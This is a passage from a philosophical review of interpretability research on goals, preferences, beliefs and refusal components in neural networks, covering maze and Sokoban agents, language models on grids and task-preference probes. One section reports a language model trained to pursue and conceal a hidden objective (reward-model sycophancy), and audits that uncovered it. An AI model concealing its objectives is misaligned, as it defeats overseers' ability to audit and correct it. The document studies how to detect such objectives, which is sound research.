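It is unclear whether the vector represents the system prompt's authority. The researchers tested each conflict in both arrangements, for instance with the system prompt requiring JSON and the user requesting plain text, and then the reverse. In two conflicts (bulleted versus numbered lists, and two ways of starting a reply), the vector made the model follow the system prompt in both arrangements. For JSON and verb tense it worked in only one, as we would expect if it promoted a particular format or tense. The evidence for a general effect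 on whose instructions the model follows therefore comes from two conflicts in one model.

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) tried to make the same model obey its system prompt by adding a vector derived partly from prompts that appealed to majority opinion. When the system prompt asked for fewer than five words and the user for more than thirty, adding the vector at sufficient strength shortened the reply. It also shortened the reply when Zeng swapped the two demands, moving the model towards the user's request. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of who gives the instruction. But the vector might simply shorten replies, and the tests used only one question.

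Most of the evidence on deference concerns only whether models agree with users about facts. The experiments on conflicting instructions add a little evidence about formatting, but none of these studies tested whether a model accepts correction or shutdown.

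## Goal pursuit in navigating and planning networks

A single reply can show refusal or deference, but pursuing a goal takes a series of actions. Much of the clearest evidence about goals inside networks therefore comes from agents that move around small artificial worlds, where researchers know every option the agent had.

### The maze and the cheese

In an early example, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to guide an agent to a piece of cheese in a maze. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each move the agent could make. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and the agent earned a reward for reaching it. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

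Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Predictions of whether it would reach the cheese, based on three distances, were correct in 82.4% of cases. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still helped predict the outcome when the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Because walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to the length of the walk, the agent seems to respond to how close the cheese is in the image rather than weigh how long it would take to reach.

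Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues. Training could not separate these goals because the cheese was always near the corner. But only the cheese earned a reward, so on Shea's account of function, going to the corner is probably an error, even if the agent navigates there competently.

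The researchers then looked inside the network. It is convolutional, so its activations form grids, called channels, whose positions correspond to regions of the picture. About halfway through, it has 128 channels with 16 × 16 activations each. The researchers inspected these and found eleven that are active where the cheese is. To test them, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place as in the original, the move changed in 11%. We shouldn't expect 100% in the first case, since both locations of the cheese may lie in the same direction from the fork. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information about things other than the cheese.

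In another test, Mini and colleagues set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner. They scored each square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead straight to it. Averaged over the squares of medium-sized mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per move, the agent has only about a 3% chance of walking a ten-step route without a wrong move. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

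### A goal or a location?

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but editing them may give the network false information about where the cheese is without changing whatever makes the agent approach cheese. Similarly, someone who wants cheese will go to the kitchen if they wrongly believe the cheese is there.

Another of their experiments fits this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, often much as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect. If it encoded the strength of the agent's goal of reaching cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to go there. The lack of effect makes sense if the vector only encodes the presence of cheese at a certain square, because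 the network already has that information.

On this reading, the channels represent where the cheese is, and the tendency to go there lies in the later weights that turn this location into moves. Researchers could test this reading with a network that has to approach the cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others, depending on the colour of the walls. If marking a square in the channels attracted the agent in one kind of maze and repelled it in the other, the channels would represent a location and not an instruction to go there.

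This distinction is easier to draw for the agent in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), because the agent receives its goal as an input. The paper reports that the agent seeks out places whose internal representations resemble that of the goal. When the researchers gave every place in one room the negative of the goal's representation, the agent systematically avoided the room, although they had not changed its goal.

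### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error on 8 × 8 boards, without being given a model of what its moves would do.

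The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer has for that square, but it did far better than a probe given the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later actions better.

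The evidence so far comes only from decoding. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. In half the levels, the intervention was meant to make the agent itself take the long route, and in the other half, to make it push a box along the long route. The table shows how often this worked in 200 levels of each type, and how often adding random vectors of similar size worked.

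| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. The contrast is clearest for boxes in the third layer. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent also solved the level, so in each successful attempt the intervention changed the agent's plan, but the agent still reached the same end by another route, which is a sign of goal pursuit.

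The study also examined checkpoints of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately probes could decode the plan, the more extra levels the agent solved when it had time to wait. This is what we would expect if training favoured the plan because it helped to solve levels, though it doesn't prove that it did.

### How the network builds its plan

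In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that researchers can read the plan in a similar agent without probes. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels". Most of these each correspond to one direction of movement, and high activation at a square means the box or agent will leave that square in that direction.

To test these labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their activations from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of this difference comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

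They also edited activations to change the agent's next action. Editing the channels for box movements worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when using a probe for the same information. For the agent's own movements, the success rate was 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the probes had also picked up channels that correlate with the plan but don't help to carry it out. These rates are lower than those for the agent's route in the first Sokoban study, but that study used levels chosen for having two good routes. This test used ordinary moves, including many where the agent was pushing a box and its own movement channels made no difference.

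The network's weights show how it constructs the plan:

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent by activating path channels at nearby squares.
2. Others extend these short segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a segment and erase it.
4. Where two segments compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

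Several interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the connections through which two directions compete, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This is close to what a role claim in Cummins's sense requires, since we know what activates the path channels, what their activation does, and how both contribute to solving levels.

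The same mechanism explains why the agent prefers short routes. Suppose that segments grow by one square per round from each end. A route of six squares is then complete after three rounds and a route of ten after five, so the agent usually takes the shorter one because it is finished first. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign in the path channels that the network represents a route's length and subtracts this penalty. They could make the agent take the longer of two routes by giving that route a head start. Saying that the agent prefers short routes therefore predicts its behavior well in ordinary levels, even though no activation represents length.

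Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a "mesa-optimizer", a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself pursues goals by internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but it is less clear where in the network the goal of getting boxes onto targets is located. Eight channels mostly represent where targets, boxes or the agent are, but none is known to represent that boxes should end up on targets. This goal seems to be implicit in the weights that start a path at every target. The agent as a whole can still have the goal, just as the chess program can have the goal of getting its queen out early.

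### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports similar tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The researchers wrote each grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, and asked the model for one move at a time.

The model's moves got worse as the task got harder. The share that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on grids of 7 × 7 squares to 78.7% on grids of 15 × 15, and from 100% on grids without inner walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that the model just tends to move in a certain direction.

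Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. A third set of grids had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the paths would do so in about half. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, describing it as trying to reach the goal in as few steps as possible predicts most of what it does, but not its behaviour near keys.

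The researchers also used probes to reconstruct the grid from activations. Before the model began to reason in text, a non-linear probe identified about 75% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1%. Even on the largest grids, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones. After the reasoning, reconstruction accuracy fell to 60%, but the next move became easier to decode. The best decoder got it right 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5%, which isn't surprising because by then the move is almost always settled. The first five moves were easier to decode before the reasoning, though the decoder got all five right in only 7.3% of cases. The chance rate would be about 0.1% if moves were random, but real routes often continue in the same direction.

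The researchers argue that many of the model's mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map. On average, 57.9% of moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This explanation would usefully separate a lack of ability from a lack of a goal, but the evidence for it is weak. Often two of the four possible moves lie on a shortest path, so a random move will frequently be right on any map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded one did, averaging 86.9% against 82.5% across the five grid sizes.

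These results all come from decoding the model's activations with probes, and the interventions mostly failed. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 runs, while patching all the layers at once always changed it. But patching every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as showing the model another grid. We therefore know that the activations contain the goal's approximate location, but not that the model uses the representation the probes read.

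### A model trained to have a hidden objective

Researchers can test methods for finding goals more directly on a model whose goal is already known. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to discover it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes the objective as "reward-model sycophancy", or doing what reward models score highly, and reports that teams identified it partly by looking at which sparse-autoencoder latents were active. According to *AuditBench* (2026), the model was also trained to conceal its objective, and three of the four teams still found it.

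This is good evidence that looking inside a model can help people work out its objective, but it doesn't show that any of the latents was the goal. A latent that is active when the model processes what reward models rate highly might just represent a fact about reward models. An investigator could still correctly infer the objective by combining that fact with the model's behaviour.

The answer is also less certain than it seems, because we know what the developers trained for but not what the model learned. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 later models that researchers had trained to have hidden tendencies. Only seven showed their tendency on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends also checking that such models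 keep their general abilities and that their reasoning and activations remain natural. According to its comparison of earlier work, Marks and colleagues report only how often their model showed the intended behaviour.

Even a model that passes may be unusually easy to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* tested four interpretability techniques and found that how well they revealed a planted behaviour depended strongly on how researchers had trained the model to show it. Success with a planted objective is therefore limited evidence that the same methods would find an objective that arose in ordinary training.

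### Preferences between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences that nobody had planted. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one it carried out. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, so that tasks with higher utilities usually won. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the model's activations when it read the task alone:

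μ̂ = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, b is a constant and w is the "preference vector". The probe's predictions for tasks it was not trained on had a correlation of 0.87 with the real utilities in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

A probe like this might only have learned which topics the model likes. To test this, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the model's role. When Gemma played its usual role, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than similar harmless ones. When the researchers prompted Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 higher. A control probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes text, scored harmful tasks lower in both cases. The preference vector therefore seems to track how the model evaluates a task in its current role, as well as what the task is about.

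Interventions on Gemma also provide evidence. Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. With a vector only 6% as long as the average activation, this raised the probability that Gemma chose the first task to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%, and random vectors of the same size had no effect. The vector also controlled Gemma's choices when the model played six other characters, although the researchers had derived the vector from choices in Gemma's usual role.

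In Qwen, by contrast, steering had no comparable effect, even though the probe's predictions were better than in Gemma. The claim that the vector causes choices is therefore justified only for Gemma. In Gemma, the probe predicted best in layer 32 but steering worked best in layer 23, so the layer where a preference is easiest to read may not be the best one for changing it. Gilg and colleagues also found several directions at right angles to each other that all predicted preferences, and they don't claim that their vector is the only one.

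The vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it might represent something broader than preference, such as whether the current character would endorse a text. The experiments also test only one choice at a time, not how Gemma pursues a task after choosing it. We don't know whether the vector affects how hard Gemma tries once it has started, or whether Gemma returns to the task after an interruption.

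### Progress without a target

A system could also reach a goal without representing it. In the children's game of hot and cold, a player finds a hidden object without knowing where it is, because others say whether each step takes them closer. A component that becomes more active as an agent approaches its goal might provide a similar signal of progress, and researchers could easily mistake it for a representation of the goal.

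There is evidence for progress signals in animals. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained mice to visit four places in a small maze in a fixed, repeating order, with a drop of water at each. The places changed from task to task, but the loop of four stayed the same. Experienced mice learned this structure. In a new task, they often went straight from the fourth place back to the first, although they had never made that trip.

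In the medial frontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, 74% of the recorded neurons tracked the mouse's progress towards the next reward, wherever the reward was. A neuron that fired halfway through a short trip also fired halfway through a long one. Speed, distance and elapsed time did not explain this.

The mouse's brain must have some information about the end of the trip, because a neuron can be active at the halfway point only if it depends in some way on how much of the trip is left. The study therefore doesn't show that mice manage without representing where they are going. Other neurons in the same area fired at a fixed point in the loop after the mouse had been at a particular place. For example, a neuron might always fire three rewards after a reward at location 6. Together, such neurons carry information about the whole sequence of places the mouse is about to visit. Their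 activity predicted some choices tens of seconds in advance, even when the researchers controlled for the mouse's previous ten choices. All these results come from recordings, so they don't show whether the neurons cause the choices. El-Gaby and colleagues propose manipulating the neurons to find out.

Other rodent studies reach different conclusions about whether frontal areas represent the current goal. *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from three animals that had to remember a goal during a delay. The recordings did not show the usual kinds of goal-specific activity. By contrast, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, found that the prefrontal cortex, hippocampus and nucleus reuniens (a part of the thalamus) of rats carried a lasting signal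 for which set of goals currently applied. Silencing the nucleus reuniens weakened the signal in the hippocampus. This shows that the nucleus reuniens supports the hippocampal signal, but it does not establish whether the rats use that signal to decide where to go.

Comparing routes can show whether part of a network tracks progress, the remaining distance or the target. Suppose an agent is five steps into a route of ten, and later ten steps into a route of twenty. A component that tracks progress, meaning the fraction of the route completed, should have the same activation both times. One that tracks the remaining distance should register five steps and then ten, and one that represents the target should depend on where the route ends. Probes on GPT-OSS-20B could estimate the distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps, but progress and distance usually change together,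 so this result is consistent with the model tracking either one.

The maze network is a clearer case. Editing one position in a channel often sent the agent to a particular square. Raising a pure progress signal could not do this, because such a signal contains no location. The Sokoban agents extend paths backwards from the targets, which they could not do if they represented only how close they were to finishing.

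### Target, plan and goal

The experiments therefore support three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. An agent may represent a target without planning a route to it, or plan a route without having a goal that explains what it does elsewhere.

| System | Target | Plan | Goal that explains behaviour across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Interventions moved it | No evidence | Not a single one, since the agent heads for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others |
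| Sokoban agents | Read from activations and weights | Interventions changed it | Getting boxes onto targets, in many levels of one game |
| GPT-OSS-20B on grids | Decoded | Decoded, mostly the next move | Reaching the goal square, with exceptions near keys; the evidence is behavioural |
| Gemma-3-27B choosing tasks | Not tested | Not tested | Interventions changed preferences between many tasks, which vary with the role |

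The last column requires the most evidence because it concerns the whole agent. Measures of goal-directedness can help to fill it in, but their results depend on which goals the researcher considers. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that goals guide rational behaviour and that they combine systematically with other goals and with new knowledge, so researchers can also look for these two properties.

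Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. In one example, a rat may want a large piece of cheese and a small piece on the left, or the large piece and a small piece on the right. Averaging the two routes takes the rat straight to the large piece, so it misses both small ones, whereas a rat that combines the goals before planning a route collects all three. Researchers could run a similar test on the maze network by marking two squares in its channels. Visiting both by a sensible route would be better evidence of a goal than walking to a point between them.

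Psychologists test whether an agent's goals combine with its knowledge by moving a reward or making it worthless. A rat that keeps running to where the water used to be is acting out of habit, while one that stops going there probably had the water as its goal. Researchers can easily move the cheese in a maze, but it is hard to make the cheese worthless to a network whose weights no longer change, because a picture of the maze can't show that the cheese has gone bad. With language models, researchers can change the value of a reward through the prompt. Gilg and colleagues told models that they adored or hated certain things, including cheese, and both the models' choices and the readings along the preference vector shifted accordingly. Researchers could run the same test on GPT-OSS-20B in its grids by telling it that the goal square was now a trap and that the key was worth having. A model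 with a flexible goal should then head for the key, and researchers could check whether the location they decode as the "goal" also moves to the key.

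## Proposed standards and the cases that divide them

Several philosophers have proposed explicit conditions for saying that a network represents, believes or wants something. The proposals combine predictive success, history and functional role in different ways, so they differ on cases that meet some of these criteria but not others.

### Harding on representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, considers a network performing a task whose outputs we can score as better or worse. Harding divides the network at some layer. The part before it turns an input into an activation, and the part after it turns the activation into an output. The activations represent a property, such as whether a request is harmful, if

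1. they carry information about the property,
2. the network uses this information to perform the task, and
3. an activation could misrepresent the property.

Researchers can test the first condition with a probe. If half the requests are harmful, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given request is harmful. If the probe's average loss on new requests is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about harmfulness.

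To test the second condition, they edit an activation so that probes for harm give less certain readings while probes for other properties give about the same ones. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information about harm. The edit has to work for every successful probe that might read the activation the way later layers do, because otherwise those layers might still get the information in another form.

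To test for misrepresentation, researchers move the activation towards the correct reading and check whether the output improves. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Similarly, if a chat model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program because it misrepresents the request as harmful, moving the activation towards "harmless" should make it answer.

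This standard relies mainly on functional role, since it covers both the information an activation carries and how the network uses it. History can enter through the choice of task. Harding compares the task to Shea's task functions, but notes that researchers often want to explain how a model performs tasks it wasn't trained to do.

One objection is that researchers can't check that an edit leaves every other property unchanged. Harding replies that they can check the properties that appear in plausible rival explanations, and compare the edit's side effects with those of random edits. If two properties can't be separated even then, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. This is reasonable, but it depends on someone having thought of the right rival explanation, such as one based on alarming words.

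Yetman rejects the third condition because misrepresentation need not cause failure. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is as useful as a perfect map to a driver who stays on the highways. This example counts against Harding's test more than against the condition, because the map does misrepresent the side streets, even though correcting them wouldn't help this driver. In a revised version of the paper, Harding accepts that misrepresentation typically, but not always, makes performance worse.

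Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task, whereas a representation should help explain behaviour on every task where its content is relevant.

### Herrmann and Levinstein on belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They look for an internal marker that the model uses to distinguish true sentences from false ones.

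| Requirement | Test | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer | Other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to check online |
| Coherence | The readings agree when someone rewords a sentence, and respect "and" and "not" | Truth in an imaginary world is equally coherent |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for cities, numbers and other subjects | The marker might track something other than truth in every subject |
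| Use | Changing the marker changes the model's answers as a change of belief would | What a belief leads a model to do also depends on its goals |

The first two requirements have already exposed weak probes. Azaria and Mitchell's probes for distinguishing true sentences from false ones did well on sentences without negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Researchers could test a direction for harm in the same way, for instance by comparing a request for bomb-making instructions with a request to leave such instructions out of a story.

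To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false inside the model and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it uses the marker.

Accuracy, coherence and uniformity mostly concern whether a reading lets us predict what the model will treat as true in new cases, while use concerns functional role. Training history plays almost no part, and Herrmann and Levinstein think a model could learn to track truth even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

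Uniformity is the most debatable requirement, because it seems to concern our convenience more than the model's beliefs. There is also some evidence that models don't meet it. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that truth could lie along different directions even for positive and negative statements about cities. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we should allow for several kinds of representation in one network.

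Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the requirement is pragmatic, but reply that a better method might still read all of a model's beliefs by one procedure, even if the beliefs are in different layers. If no such method exists, they would say the model as a whole may track truth but has no single representation of it. That seems right, so failing this requirement counts more against a claim about one component than against the claim that the model has beliefs.

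### Goldstein and Levinstein on minds

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions on representation from rival theories. A system's internal states should

- carry information about the world,
- affect what the system does,
- support reasoning of a familiar kind,
- mirror the structure of what they represent, and
- come from a process of selection.

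They argue that language models meet all five. But to have beliefs and desires, a model also needs stable dispositions to act. Roughly, a system wants something if it is disposed to do what would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

This account draws on all three criteria. Its selection condition comes from theories based on history, its conditions on effects and reasoning concern functional role, and its emphasis on action fits Dennett's view. To test for stable dispositions, researchers could give a model the same objective in many different prompts and check whether its actions keep serving that objective.

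In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought language models' behaviour was too limited to reveal their beliefs. Coding agents now provide much better evidence, because they divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe these agents as having beliefs and desires, but still consider the question open, partly because an agent's goal comes from the user's instructions. That alone is a weak reason, since an employee can adopt an employer's goal and really pursue it.

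A more serious objection is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. One of the two replies Goldstein and Levinstein suggest is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This fits Gilg and colleagues' finding that Gemma's preferences changed with the character it played. But Gilg and colleagues also found that the same vector steered Gemma's choices in several roles, so a component might help to realise opposite desires in different conversations. Calling that component "the model's desire" for any particular thing would then be misleading.

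The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. This reply works only if the goal makes testable predictions. Shapira and colleagues' results count against the goal of pleasing the user, because a user's wrong claim had about the same effect when the user would not see the answer.

### Chalmers on thought logging

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building a system that lists a model's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, such a "thought log" might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

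This is harder than listing the concepts active in a network. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might represent that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. The log must also record which attitude the model takes to each proposition.

Chalmers expects a theory of content to combine two principles, making what a state represents depend on both the information it carries and how the system uses it. Together, the principles resemble a functional role, though some versions of the first are limited to correlations that held during evolution or training.

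None of the methods Chalmers reviewed comes close to a full log:

- Probes need examples where researchers already know the answer, which are easier to get for beliefs about a board game than for goals.
- Editing single facts gives uneven results. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome recommended flying to Rome to see it, but didn't mention it when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called".
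- Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. A latent labelled "sycophancy" may be active whenever a model flatters someone, even if the model has no goal of flattering and doesn't represent flattery at all.
- Models' written reasoning is often incomplete or inaccurate.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a newer, more open-ended method that uses "activation oracles", language models that take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them. An oracle's answer might describe a goal that nobody had thought to look for, but researchers would still need independent evidence that the answer was true.

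Some critics would object that AI systems have no minds and so have no attitudes to log. Chalmers replies that we can define broader "generalised propositional attitudes" that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat has the goal of reaching a certain temperature. This avoids the objection but makes each log entry less informative. A log that listed "refuse this request" as a goal would not show that the model refuses in the sense that a person does.

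### Four dividing cases

The standards of predictive success, history and functional role often lead to the same conclusion. For example, a component would meet all three if it makes a model refuse harmful requests, training kept it for that reason, and it helps us predict refusals. In the four cases below, the standards lead to different conclusions.

**Inserted vector.** An engineer adds a fixed vector to every activation at one layer, and the model then refuses every request.

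**Repurposed component.** Training kept a component because it made the model refuse harmful requests. A company later compresses the weights to save memory. As a side effect, the component now makes the model add a warning to its answer instead of refusing.

**Redundant pair.** Components A and B are both active on harmful requests, and either one is enough to make the model refuse.

**Dormant direction.** Adding a certain vector makes the model refuse, but activations never extend along it in normal use.

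The table gives each criterion's verdict on the claim that producing refusals is the component's job.

| Case | Predictive success | History | Functional role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted vector | Yes, if we compare runs with and without it | Not from training, but yes from design | It contributes to refusals but is not a refusal state |
| Repurposed component | No, it predicts warnings | Yes, and it now malfunctions | No, its role is to add warnings |
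| Redundant pair | Yes for the pair, but hardly for A or B alone | Yes for each, if training kept each for this effect | Yes for each |
| Dormant direction | Only when someone adds the vector | No | No |

The inserted vector is the same for every request, so it carries no information about whether a request is harmful and fails Harding's first condition for representing harm. It also fails the first clause of our definition of a refusal state, because disallowed requests don't cause it. If the engineer used a harm detector to insert the vector only on harmful requests, the vector could have the right causes as well as the right effects.

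The criteria conflict most over the repurposed component. It no longer does the job it acquired through its history, and nothing in that history favoured its present role. But it may represent harm both before and after the compression, because it is active on the same requests and the network still uses that information. A claim about what a component represents can therefore remain true when a claim about its role becomes false. On Harding's test, the network no longer uses the information to refuse requests but does use it to add warnings.

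For the redundant pair, suppose researchers send 500 harmful requests in each of four conditions: neither component ablated, only A ablated, only B ablated, and both ablated. The model refuses 95% of the requests in the first three conditions and 5% in the last. The rule "refuses if harmful" is then wrong in 550 of the 2,000 runs. Adding "unless A is ablated" leaves the number of errors at 550, while adding "unless both are ablated" reduces it to 100. The criterion of predictive success therefore favours the pair over either member.

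A simple version of Harding's test for use would also miss both components, because ablating either one alone doesn't change the final output. Harding recognises that backup mechanisms can hide an effect and suggests measuring it in the layers just after the intervention. On Cummins's view, each component has the function, as each kidney does. It is less clear whether training kept both for the same reason, since a second component may bring little benefit once the first works. But if training sometimes switched components off at random, as some methods do, each would have lowered the loss when the other was off.

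The dormant direction resembles the misleading one in the patching illusion, but the verdict depends on what counts as normal use. A sprinkler that has never gone off still has the function of putting out fires. Similarly, if rare attacks activated the direction during training, and training rewarded the refusals that followed, then producing refusals would be its function by the historical criterion. It might also have that functional role, because the same attacks would activate it again. Researchers should therefore test unusual prompts and, if possible, examine the training data before they call a direction dormant.

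### Do the criteria compete?

One view is that the standards answer different questions. It can be true that training kept the repurposed component because it caused refusals, that the component now adds warnings, and that knowing its activation helps us predict those warnings. These statements conflict only if we present each as describing the component's "job" without saying what we mean by the word.

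Each answer is also useful to someone. An engineer who wants to remove the warnings needs to know what the component does now, while someone checking whether compression damaged the model needs to know what the component did before compression. A company building a monitor mainly needs good predictions. Chalmers defends a similar pluralism, in which a model's algorithm and its beliefs and goals can both be good explanations of the same behaviour.

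The opposing view is that some conflicts remain however carefully we word the claims. On Shea's account, the two networks with identical weights, one trained on human labels and the other on labels from a keyword filter, can represent different things. Someone who follows Dennett would deny this, because every prediction about one network also holds for the other, and the two accounts can't both be right.

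Pluralism also makes labels easier to defend than they should be. If any of the three criteria can justify a label, a researcher whose component fails two of them can appeal to the third. People who later read "refusal component" won't know which criterion the component met. Researchers could prevent this by naming their criterion before they run the experiment.

Pluralism seems right about role claims, because "job" can mean either what a component did that got it kept or what it does now. It is harder to defend for content claims, because a component's content determines when it makes a mistake, such as whether activating on the frozen-program question is an error. A pluralist can answer that it is an error relative to the task of detecting harmful requests but not relative to the task of matching keywords. This removes the contradiction, but we then have to name the task whenever we say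 the component made a mistake. Harding ties representations to tasks, which Yetman criticises for limiting what they explain, but which is an advantage here.
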